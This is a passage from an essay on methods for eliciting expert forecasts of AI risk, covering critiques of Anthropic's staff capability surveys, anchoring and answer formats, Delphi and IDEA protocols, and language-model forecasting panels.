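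There is a decent case for checking only the yes answers, however, as Anthropic did. If people misread the threshold as easier than it was, their no answers would still stand, because somebody who thinks the model fails an easy test will also think it fails a hard one. And if the model was far from replacing anybody, we would expect almost every yes to be a mistake and almost every no to be correct. Several of the five who answered yes had also seemed to contradict themselves elsewhere in the survey, which is a good reason to ask them what they meant. With only 16 respondents, leaving known misreadings in the data would have made the results less reliable.

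This defence works for people who had an easier threshold in mind, but not for those who had a "different" one or who changed their minds on reflection. People who said no could also have reflected and become less sure. Contacting everyone would have taken eleven more conversations.

METR rated the selective follow-up a minor problem. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic acknowledged "some selection bias" in a similar exercise. After staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, Anthropic investigated each claim and found the contribution real but smaller than claimed or of a different kind. It didn't investigate in the same way whether staff had overlooked or underrated other contributions.

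### What respondents knew about the threshold

Staff who took the Opus 4.6 survey knew what it was for. According to METR, which saw the questionnaire, the title named the safety level at stake, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label might anchor people toward understating the model's abilities. The label gives no numerical estimate, but it still presents respondents with an expected answer before they have thought of their own.

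The answer options worried METR more. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A company where all 16 respondents put the chance at 1% and a company where all 16 put it at 45% would both report 0 of 16, although the second should be very worried. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording and a larger sample.

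Readers can also take too much reassurance from a survey that finds no cause for alarm. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that the question should be whether the results rule out the model being one, and he thought they didn't. (This reading relies on a commenter's correction, which removed a stray "not" from his sentence.) He has a point, but only one yes in 18 is some evidence that the model wasn't a replacement yet, and much weaker evidence about the following three months.

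### The last verdict, colleagues and money

Respondents to the second survey could also have read the verdict on the first model. They could then easily have reasoned that Opus 4.5 fell short and the new model is somewhat better, so it probably falls short too. None of the 16 thought that Opus 4.6 was a bigger step forward than Opus 4.5 had been. But a series of modest steps can still cross a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and successive models score 80, 88, 96 and 104, the fourth model crosses it with a gain no larger than the one before. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a biology test, and the same concern applies to staff who compare each model with the previous one.

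In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the models well below its human researchers or engineers. If these judgments are right, they are useful background for the next respondent, but each one also makes it harder for that respondent to answer yes.

Colleagues may also influence respondents' answers. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, didn't expect that model to be dangerous but thought the survey had a clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. Someone replying to a direct message from the team running an evaluation is not anonymous, so normative influence could affect the follow-up even if the original form prevented it. People who work together also hear the same stories about a model's successes and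 failures, so 16 colleagues provide less evidence than 16 independent respondents would.

Financial interests could bias answers in either direction. An employee with shares in the company loses money if a yes delays a profitable release, but may gain if investors hear that the model can nearly do research by itself. Enthusiasm about a new tool also makes a yes more likely, and the inflated early claims about Mythos Preview suggest that this happens. So we can't assume that staff understate what their employer's models can do. An organiser could ask respondents about their shareholdings and compare the answers, but a comparison among 16 people would show little.

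After Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports would meet the standard that applies above the threshold, so that Anthropic wouldn't have to depend on subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed it. A respondent asked about Opus 4.6 who knew this had less reason to fear that answering yes would create trouble for everyone else.

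### Evidence that only insiders have

The best argument for asking staff is that they have seen the model at work. Respondents reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some human help. They also found that it overlooked simple solutions, struggled to change its plans in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases. A benchmark score would show little of this, and outside testers often have too little time with a model to discover such patterns. For example, external researchers worked under severe time limits when they tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished research problem.

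This experience helps most in judging what a model can do now, but the Opus 4.6 survey mainly asked staff to forecast what the model could do after three months of scaffolding improvements. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted guesses about a model's upper limit from people who hadn't used the model much. Scaffolding can also make a great difference. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, more than double the speedup it achieved with the standard one. Someone who had used only the standard scaffold would have had little basis for predicting that result.

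METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the published evidence wasn't enough to show this. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't.) METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of science. Anthropic didn't have that record when it had to decide in February 2026 whether to release the model.

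## Designs that protect the first estimate

The simplest way to protect an expert's first estimate is to record it before she sees the panel's median, as the IDEA protocol does. Once she has seen the median, nobody can find out what she would have said without it.

When panel members give their first estimates before seeing one another's figures, those figures can't influence the estimates, and researchers have a starting point for measuring later revisions. This takes an extra round of work. Some first answers will also be poor, because people give them before anyone has cleared up ambiguous wording.

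On a panel with several questions, organisers need to collect all the first estimates before anyone discusses anything, which the benchmark workshop didn't do.

Other people's numbers can still influence an estimate given in private, since many AI researchers have read forecasts of extinction or heard colleagues give theirs. After collecting each estimate, organisers could ask which figures the person remembers seeing or hearing. If most of a panel remembers the same figure, such as 10%, its members' estimates are less independent than they look.

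### What goes in the briefing

Background material can undo this protection if it includes earlier forecasts, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Organisers lose little by leaving these forecasts out, because they are only other people's opinions and experts can see them in the second round. Leaving out base rates is a bigger loss, since experts may need them to give a sensible first estimate.

A balanced list of forecasts is hard to construct. If a briefing includes forecasts of 0.01%, 1% and 50% to represent every side, the median is 1% and the mean is about 17%, so respondents could form very different ideas of what is normal. Organisers could instead list forecasts in proportion to how many people hold them, but that would require a good survey, which is often what they are trying to produce.

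The people running an elicitation could also describe the arguments and leave out the numbers. Experts would then learn why some people expect a catastrophe without learning how likely those people think it is.

### Arguing against one's own answer

If an anchor works by bringing one-sided facts to mind, people should be able to weaken it by looking for facts on the other side. Clausen and Welsh cite two studies, one of them by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in which considering contradictory information reduced anchoring.

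Herzog and Hertwig (2009) used a similar instruction to improve accuracy. They asked people to imagine that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two answers gave more accurate results than it did for people who were just asked to estimate twice. With this method, an expert who first says 10% and then 3% would have a combined estimate of 6.5%, or about 5.5% if the organiser averages in log-odds.

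Asking experts to "consider the opposite" is ambiguous for AI risk, because someone who answers 1% could be too high or too low. If the organiser asks only why a catastrophe might not happen, everybody's estimates will probably fall. The organiser should therefore ask for reasons why the first answer might be too high and reasons why it might be too low.

Even this may not be neutral for very small risks. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a call for ideas after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute described a "Heisenberg effect", in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. A respondent who spends ten minutes listing ways AI could kill everyone may raise her estimate simply because she has pictured them.

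### Four questions instead of one

IDEA's four-step question was designed mainly against overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the organisers ask how many companies will report next year that AI agents broke into their systems without human direction. An expert might answer:

1. Lowest plausible number: 10
2. Highest plausible number: 200
3. Best guess: 40
4. Confidence that the range contains the true number: 50%

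Stretching her range to the 80% level by IDEA's rule gives −8 to 296 companies, and the lower bound is impossible. If the analyst stretches the range on a logarithmic scale instead, it becomes roughly 4 to 525, which avoids the negative bound but raises the upper bound by more than 200 companies.

Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each of these ranges and run simulations to combine them. If experts' ranges are too narrow, the model will understate the chance of very large losses.

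Letting people state their own confidence seems to help. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the abstract of an early test of the four-step question, in which ranges at the 80% level contained the truth 68.1% of the time. The researchers called this a substantial improvement on previous studies, though differences in the experts and questions could explain some of the improvement.

There is less evidence that giving the range first protects the best guess. In three online experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to give their best guess either before or after the range. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges. When the experiments were pooled, people who gave the range first made slightly better guesses, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Both groups were overconfident, since their 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time.

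The bounds can also become anchors. Suppose someone thinks the probability of a catastrophe could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. If she then settles on the midpoint, she will say about 10%, or about 1.4% if she thinks in ratios. For a panel that needs only a best guess, three additional answers per question are a lot of extra work for a small gain in accuracy.

### Asking for a whole distribution

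Respondents can also describe how likely they think each possible value is. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, tested whether this reduces anchoring. They registered their hypotheses in advance and asked 732 Americans about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in Rome on a past date.

Before estimating the average price, some participants said whether it was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. Some then stated the average directly. Others drew a histogram, dividing 100% among 16 price bands from $0 to $799, from which the researchers calculated the average. A control group drew a histogram without seeing an anchor.

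| How participants answered | Average after $134 | Average after $546 | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the average | $292 | $481 | $189 | 0.53 |
| Drew a histogram | $339 | $418 | $80 | 0.16 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages, and the index uses medians.)

Drawing a histogram cut the gap by more than half, but the anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. Their standard deviation averaged $151 in the control group, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one, so people who saw either anchor considered a narrower range of prices. The high anchor also removed most of the long upper tail, lowering the average skewness from 0.36 to 0.05. The low anchor had no significant effect on skewness.

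Narrowing an expert's distribution can greatly reduce the probability she gives to rare disasters. Suppose her forecast of yearly losses from AI follows a bell curve, and an anchor shrinks its standard deviation by 11%, as the high anchor did here, without moving the average. The probability she gives to a loss at least three of the original standard deviations above the average would fall from about 0.13% to 0.04%. An organiser who compared only the panel's average forecasts would see no change.

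Holm and colleagues had expected a smaller gap, partly because a histogram is less like the anchor than a single number is. The price bands may also have pulled both histogram groups toward the middle. Somebody who spreads 100% evenly over the 16 bands produces an average of about $400, whichever anchor they saw. Both histogram groups were closer to $400 than the groups that stated an average were. The control group's average was $363, well above the true $279.50. The researchers got similar results after removing the top and bottom bands, but the remaining bands also centre on $400.

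Still, participants who drew a histogram came closer to the true average, by $32 after the low anchor and $37 after the high one. This benefit may be lost if the organiser also asks them for a headline figure. When people drew the histogram first and then stated the average, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups still differed by about $145. Calculating the average from the distribution is better than asking for it separately.

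Participants needed instructions, comprehension questions and a practice histogram before they could start. The method also doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because a single probability describes the whole distribution. It suits questions about deaths, losses, or the year something will happen.

### Warnings, training and payment

Warning people about anchoring and paying them for accuracy seem to do little to reduce it, although both would be much cheaper than protecting the first estimate. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect, and Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people had trouble avoiding it even after a warning. People who have been warned that a number may influence them still have to guess how much it did.

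The hotel experiment is consistent with this. Participants could earn up to $5 for an accurate answer, and those who stated an average still had an anchoring index of 0.53. But everyone could earn money, so we can't tell whether the index would have been higher without the payment.

Training has a better record, but the gains in the Good Judgment Project probably came from better starting points, so they aren't evidence that forecasters could resist a bad one. Holm and colleagues found that people who scored well on tests of reasoning and financial literacy drew more accurate histograms, but the anchors' effect on accuracy did not clearly depend on those scores.

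### Choosing between pairs of numbers

Clausen and Welsh tried to reduce the anchor's influence by showing participants other numbers. In their football experiment, participants also made forecasts with a computer tool called More-or-Less Elicitation, which showed them ten pairs of random scores between 0 and 300. For each pair, they moved a slider to show which score they thought was closer to the truth and how sure they were.

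The tool turns each choice into an estimate. If someone can't choose between 100 and 200, the estimate is 150. If they are 90% sure that 100 is closer, it is 110. The final forecast is the average of the ten estimates.

With this tool, the correlation between anchors and forecasts fell from 0.27 to 0.02. But the average error was 46 points, compared with 40 when people gave their forecasts directly. The range of random scores may partly explain the higher error, because a participant who has no idea will end up near 150, the middle of the range.

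For a question about extinction, it would be a serious problem that the range of probabilities the tool uses is arbitrary, because the range would influence unsure respondents much as an arbitrary anchor does. If the tool drew pairs of probabilities evenly from 0% to 100%, it would push these respondents toward 50%. If it drew the pairs evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to certainty, it would push them toward 0.1%. Extending that scale down to 1 in 100 million would push them toward 0.01%.

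### Very small probabilities

Every format for a small probability gives people a starting point. The table shows the superforecasters' final median estimate for extinction by AI in four formats.

| Format | Same probability | Possible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.38% | 1%, the smallest whole number above zero |
| X in 100,000 | 380 in 100,000 | The 100,000 in the question |
| 1 in X | 1 in 263 | A round number such as 1,000 |
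| Logarithmic scale | 2.4 | The ends or middle of the scale |

The last row uses the formula in *The Improbability Scale*, −log₁₀(*p*). An event that is certain to happen scores 0, and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. On this scale, the tournament's two medians for the public, 2% and 1 in 30 million, are 1.7 and 7.5. Respondents can express tiny probabilities without counting zeros, but an error of one point changes the answer tenfold. The midpoint of a 0-to-10 slider on this scale is 1 in 100,000, whereas the midpoint of a percentage slider is 50%.

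Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note in *Measuring subjective probabilities* that people who answer in percentages seem to use 50% too often, perhaps to mean "I don't know".

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing them the likelihood of other risks for comparison tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but it didn't bring answers on the different scales closer together or make the estimates agree better with the same people's ratings on other kinds of scale.

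This is the best available evidence on why the public's estimates fell so far in the tournament's follow-up. The new format and the examples probably both affected the answers, and we can't rely on the examples to correct for the format. But Persoskie and Downs asked about hazards in general, so their studies don't measure the size of either effect for extinction.

Part of the difficulty may be that people react to the numbers in a ratio as well as to its value. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an event less likely when they read "1 in 20" than when they read "10 in 200", though both mean 5%.

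Words on a probability scale can help people find their place, but they are also reference points. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical experts with both numbers and words. The scale's designers placed the words near the numbers instead of directly beside them so that experts wouldn't read the words as translations of the numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to find and validate better ways to elicit low probabilities, but it does not appear to have published results from that project.

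### Reporting results under several formats

Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, point out that risk research has no standard measure for these estimates. Until it has one, organisers can assign formats at random and publish the results for each format.

Suppose half a panel answers in percentages and gives a median of 2%, while the other half answers in odds and gives a median of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. If a policymaker is considering a safety measure that is justified when the risk is above 0.01%, she can go ahead, because both figures are well above that. If the measure is justified only above 1%, her decision depends on the answer format. She should know this before she relies on either number, and she couldn't if only the 2% median were published.

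Organisers can randomise the examples in the instructions in the same way. If the median estimate is 1% among people who see an example of 0.1%, and 3% among people who see 10%, the anchoring index is about 0.24 in log-odds. Averaging the two groups won't necessarily remove the bias, so a third group with no example is worth including. In the hotel experiment, the midpoint of the two anchored histogram groups was about $379, which was $16 above the control group.

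Randomising the order of questions takes almost no effort in an online survey. It spreads the effect of earlier answers on later ones across the questions and lets researchers measure that effect, but doesn't remove it. Some questions have to stay in order, such as a general question followed by a detailed one that would reveal too much if it came first.

The main drawback is sample size, since splitting thirty experts among four versions leaves only seven or eight in each. A panel with many questions can avoid this problem by giving every expert all the versions, each on different questions. One person might answer in percentages about cyberattacks and in odds about pandemics, while another does the reverse. Each expert then contributes to the estimate of the format's effect, although switching between formats may confuse people.

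### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem starts with asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that one number can't show how much ignorance there is.

He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, since only one side is known to have one. He calls this the *belief*. The evidence against is 2/6, which leaves a *plausibility* of 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility is the share of sides nobody has seen. Someone who had to give a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, based on the visible sides.

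For AI risk, Lohn recommends keeping the probability question and also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, with the remainder counted as ignorance.

The answers could show that people disagree about something other than what their probabilities suggest. Lohn shows that the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same belief in catastrophe:

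| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These two people would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Lohn doesn't think this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest different beliefs as well, but nobody asked them the questions needed to check.

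The table also shows a weakness in the approach. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the supporting evidence by all the evidence, which leaves out the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would be about as natural, and would raise the sceptic's probability from 0.1% to 25%. A policymaker deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs a probability or some other rule for acting under ignorance, because a range from 0.05% to 99.85% is of very little use to her.

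Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest as ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard method (Dempster's rule) gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2%. Another (Yager's rule), which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

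Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of panels on AI risk. If twenty experts read the same essay and each assigned 20% of their belief to catastrophe and left the rest uncommitted, either rule would give a combined belief of about 99%. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence. It works more like an average and would leave this panel at 20%.

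Organisers can ask Lohn's two questions and publish each expert's answers without using any of these rules. But people have less practice rating evidence than giving probabilities, and the ratings may be just as easy to anchor. An expert who has already written 25% for the probability could easily write 25% for the evidence too, so organisers should ask a random half of the panel about the evidence first.

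## Designs for feedback and later rounds

After a panel gives its first estimates, the organiser has to decide what to show the experts and how many more rounds to hold. Later rounds take up the experts' time and expose them to each other's numbers, so they are worth holding only if they make the estimates more accurate or at least reveal why the experts disagree.

### Whether Delphi beats a simple average

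The simplest alternative to Delphi is to ask people once and average their answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed studies that compared the two methods. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

Only five of the 12 studies reported a statistically significant gain over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. Five more favoured Delphi, but inconsistently or by a margin that could have been due to chance. In the remaining two, the gain depended on the question. Parenté and colleagues found that panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. Jolson and Rossow found that computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others.

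Both results are discouraging for AI risk elicitation. The main questions are whether a catastrophe will happen, and knowing how to build AI systems may not make someone an expert on the chance of extinction.

Delphi also beat ordinary group meetings in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. But in an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured methods. One of these is the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, talk face to face, then estimate again privately, much as in the IDEA protocol. Of six studies comparing it with Delphi, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference.

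Graefe, in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, put ten factual questions to 227 people, with 11 groups for each of the four methods, and found that no method was best overall. He had chosen a task for which participants didn't hold different pieces of the relevant knowledge, so they had little to learn from each other. A panel that mixes hackers, economists and AI researchers might gain more from discussion.

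Comparing a panel's last average with its first also can't show whether feedback improved the answers, because people may simply do better when they think about a question twice. Some researchers checked this by having a control group re-estimate without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, feedback in those studies either gave panels no advantage over the control groups or left them less accurate. However, the feedback was mostly a mean or median, with no reasons.

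### Figures, reasons or both

Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) reports an experiment on sharing reasons between rounds. Some participants received no feedback, some saw the group's means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without any averages.

People who saw reasons improved the most. They were less inclined to change their forecasts than the others, but when they did, they tended to move toward the truth. People who saw averages or nothing made larger changes, but these didn't tend to make them more accurate. An organiser therefore shouldn't judge feedback by how much it makes people revise.

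Rowe and Wright infer that pressure to conform changes more forecasts than information does, but that the changes due to information are improvements. The results fit the claim about information well. The claim about conformity is more doubtful, because people who saw no feedback also made large changes, and they had nobody to conform to.

For practical use, Rowe and Wright recommend showing the mean or median together with everyone's reasons. They cite some evidence from Best (1974) that adding reasons to a median improves accuracy. But nobody in the 1996 experiment saw both, so we can't learn from it whether adding a median to the reasons helps or hurts. An organiser could test this by showing the reasons first, collecting new estimates, then showing the figures and asking again.

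Classical Delphi asks for reasons only from experts whose estimates fall outside the interquartile range. Rowe and Wright tentatively prefer to ask everyone, since two experts with the same estimate may have reached it in different ways. Asking everyone also means that an expert can't avoid having to give reasons by moving toward the median.

There is much less evidence on whether to show experts the median or every answer. Showing every answer seems better, at least on a small panel, because experts can see how many others agree with them, as they could with the histograms in the 272-expert Delphi.

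### Two tests of the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol combines numerical estimates with discussion, and researchers have tested it on questions with known answers. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, uses data from the US intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The 150 participants worked in groups of about ten to forecast political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. No participant answered more than 96 of the 155 questions.

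Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had better Brier scores and gave narrower ranges after the discussion than before it. They had no control group, and they acknowledge that participants could have improved just by reconsidering their answers.

Hanea and colleagues found that people who posted more comments and read more shared material had better scores. This supports the idea that discussion helps, but conscientious people may both join in more and forecast better. The researchers found no clear relationship between this activity and the width of people's ranges, so they suspect that participants became more confident from seeing other people's ranges rather than from anything they learned in the discussion.

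They also report that estimates within a group were about as correlated after the discussion as before. That is reassuring, because averaging would help less if discussion made everyone's errors more alike.

The second test, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked marine scientists and others about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could check 13 of the 14 answers. Of the 76 people who completed the first round, 58 stayed for the second, in eight groups.

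| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual's error score | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group's error score | About 0.03 | 0.027 |
| Share of true values inside the median group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

(Lower error scores are better. The first-round individual figure includes people who later left.)

Averaging the first-round answers reduced the error more than the second round did afterwards. An organiser with a small budget should therefore recruit a group before paying for a second round.

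When individuals changed a best estimate, the median participant moved closer to the truth 67% of the time. For groups, the figure was 52%, with a confidence interval of 44% to 60%, so a group's revision was about as likely to make an estimate worse as to improve it. Six of the eight groups still became more accurate overall.

Some of the largest individual improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant was asked for the average number of starfish a diver would count in a two-minute tow and answered 60. During the discussion, the participant wrote that 60 was wrong and, after analysing the data, corrected it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. A second round is valuable if it catches errors like that, though when unclear wording causes them, piloting the questions might catch them with less effort. This study had no control group either.

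### More agreement and both rounds in print

For most panels on AI risk, and in some other fields, the only observable improvement is that experts agree more. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes an IDEA panel on how African species respond to different land uses. In the second round, the standard error of the experts' scores fell for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. The researchers had expected this, because the discussion was meant to make experts interpret the questions more consistently. But the standard errors would also have fallen if the experts had drifted toward a wrong average.

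Readers can investigate a change between rounds only if the organisers publish both rounds. Rowe and Wright complain that some Delphi researchers give only the final aggregate. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their 1999 review, adds that few studies test the method's accuracy, and that the few that do often leave out the relevant conditions.

Publishing only the average estimates before and after revision isn't enough, because a panel can appear to converge when members drop out. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and the expert who answered 40% leaves. The mean falls from 11.6% to 4.5% and the range shrinks by about three-quarters, though nobody has revised an estimate. Organisers should publish each person's answers under a codename, mark who left, and include the feedback each person saw.

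In the reef study, people who left after the first round had been as accurate as those who stayed. Those who stayed then improved in the second round, so keeping the leavers' old answers made the groups' answers slightly less accurate. An organiser might reasonably leave these people out of the final aggregate, but should then recalculate the first-round aggregate without them.

### Names, earlier answers and the number of rounds

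Panels differ in how much participants know about who gave each estimate. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, written for people who run clinical trials, advises removing names from the graphs of first estimates so that seniority and reputation don't affect how others read them. Participants may still identify themselves when they defend an estimate aloud. IDEA allows this and keeps the second estimate private.

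The mixed results for Delphi and nominal groups suggest that meeting face to face does no great harm if final answers stay private. They don't isolate the effect of hiding names, because the two methods also differ in how people exchange reasons. But codenames are easy to use, and they let a junior employee disagree with a famous researcher without giving their name.

Organisers have more trouble deciding what to do with a person's own previous answer. The reef study gave participants a blank form for the second round, but they had already seen their first answers in the feedback graphs. In *Measuring what matters*, a study of immunisation programmes in the Pacific, experts received reports showing their own ratings beside the group's means. Neither study randomly varied what people saw, so we can't tell whether a reminder of the old answer made anyone less willing to change it.

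Pre-filling the answer box with an expert's earlier figure, as in the 272-expert Delphi, probably biases the new answer towards it, while leaving the box blank adds noise. One compromise is to collect a fresh answer first, then show the old one and ask which the expert stands by. Suppose an expert who said 2% in May writes 4% in June. When she sees the 2%, she might realise she had forgotten an argument, or explain that she has become more worried. The organiser keeps both figures and her response to the comparison.

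Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds, on limited evidence. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the fourth round and then levelled off, while in another it rose until the third and then fell. They advise stopping when answers are stable, even if people still disagree, because further rounds could force a consensus on experts who have good reasons for their different forecasts. More rounds also make busy people more likely to drop out.

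### Checking everybody's answers the same way

If organisers contact people between rounds to ask what they meant, they should contact everyone or choose people without regard to their answers. Otherwise the count can go wrong, as in the earlier example of a laboratory that questioned only the staff who said yes.

On a large panel, interviewing a random sample from each side is enough. Suppose 40 of 200 experts say that an AI system has crossed a threshold and 160 say it hasn't. The organiser interviews 20 from each side and finds that five of the yes answers and one of the no answers were mistakes. At those rates, ten of the 40 yes answers should be no and eight of the 160 no answers should be yes, so the corrected count is 38 yes answers. Checking only the yes answers would have given about 30.

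The figure of eight is very uncertain because only one mistake was found among the no answers, so the organiser should report it as a range. Interviewers should use the same script for everyone and, where possible, not already know what the person answered.

### Separating second thoughts from social influence

Organisers can test how feedback and people's own earlier answers affect revisions by randomising who sees each. For example, experts might be asked, "What is the probability that a single AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $10 billion of damage by the end of 2030?" Everyone gives a private first estimate, and the median is 8%. Two weeks later, the organisers randomly assign each person one of four versions of the second form. Each version either shows or hides the person's previous answer, and either shows or hides the group's figures.

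The table gives invented results for how far, in log-odds, people moved toward the median. The figure in brackets is the new estimate of someone who began at 2% and moved by that amount.

| | Group's figures hidden | Group's figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Previous answer hidden | 0.2 (2.4%) | 0.7 (3.9%) |
| Previous answer shown | 0.1 (2.2%) | 0.4 (3.0%) |

The control group, in the top left, moved 0.2 toward a median they hadn't seen. Some may have thought of new arguments or read the news. Chance also contributes, since extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones. An organiser who ran only the top-right version would wrongly attribute all of the 0.7 movement to the feedback.

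The group's figures moved people's estimates by 0.5 in the top row and 0.3 in the bottom row. These differences measure social influence but don't separate learning from conformity.

Comparing down each column shows that seeing one's own previous answer reduced movement by 0.1 when the group's figures were hidden and by 0.3 when they were visible. In this example, people who could see their old answer gave less weight to the group.

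If experts who saw their earlier figure on the form stayed closer to it than experts who didn't, that wouldn't prove they were anchored, because the figure might have reminded them of good reasons for it. Experts may also remember a figure the form hides, so the organisers should ask everyone what they think they said before. To learn which form gives better forecasts, the organisers would need to run the same experiment on questions that resolve soon.

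Participants also must not discuss the question during the experiment, because those who have seen the group's figures could pass them on to those who are not supposed to see them.

A panel of ten would have two or three people in each box, and one unusual revision could reverse the result. If revisions have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size *d* is roughly

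*N* = (5.6 × *s* / *d*)²

Suppose *s* is 0.8 in log-odds. Seeing the group's figures had an average effect of 0.4 across the two rows, which takes about 125 people to detect. Seeing one's previous answer had an average effect of 0.2, which takes about 500. Testing whether seeing that answer weakens the group's influence (the difference between 0.5 and 0.3) takes about 2,000 people, four times as many.

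With ten people, the smallest effect the organisers could reliably detect is a change of about 1.4 in log-odds. Moving from 2% to the median of 8% is a change of 1.45, so they could reliably detect the group's influence only if people moved almost all the way to the median.

Thirteen panels of ten could use the same design and pool their results, which would be enough to measure the effect of seeing the group's figures. Alternatively, a single panel of ten could answer dozens of questions, with each person seeing different versions of the feedback on different questions. That would show how those ten people respond to feedback, but other experts might respond differently.

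### Panels made of language models

A much cheaper way to try out a design is to give it to language models. Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi run entirely by models so that outsiders could reproduce the probabilities in a safety case. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. (This is a different Lorenz from the one behind the Zurich experiment.)

In one design, a single model took on five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona wrote an estimate with reasons, another model instance summarised these without naming the personas, and the personas then revised their estimates.

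To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that record how often various AI agents complete hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the rest. Panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the prediction was simply the average of the other agents.

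The panels did well because they knew something about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions on two of the benchmarks were no longer useful. The panels were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

This is good evidence that models can place one AI agent's score among others, a far easier task than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The accuracy tests used a single round with no feedback, so the result isn't evidence for Delphi.

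Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. On the benchmark workshop's malware question, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 points and the Opus panel by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Matching Group A is a weak test, though, because the group had only three members for most of the workshop.

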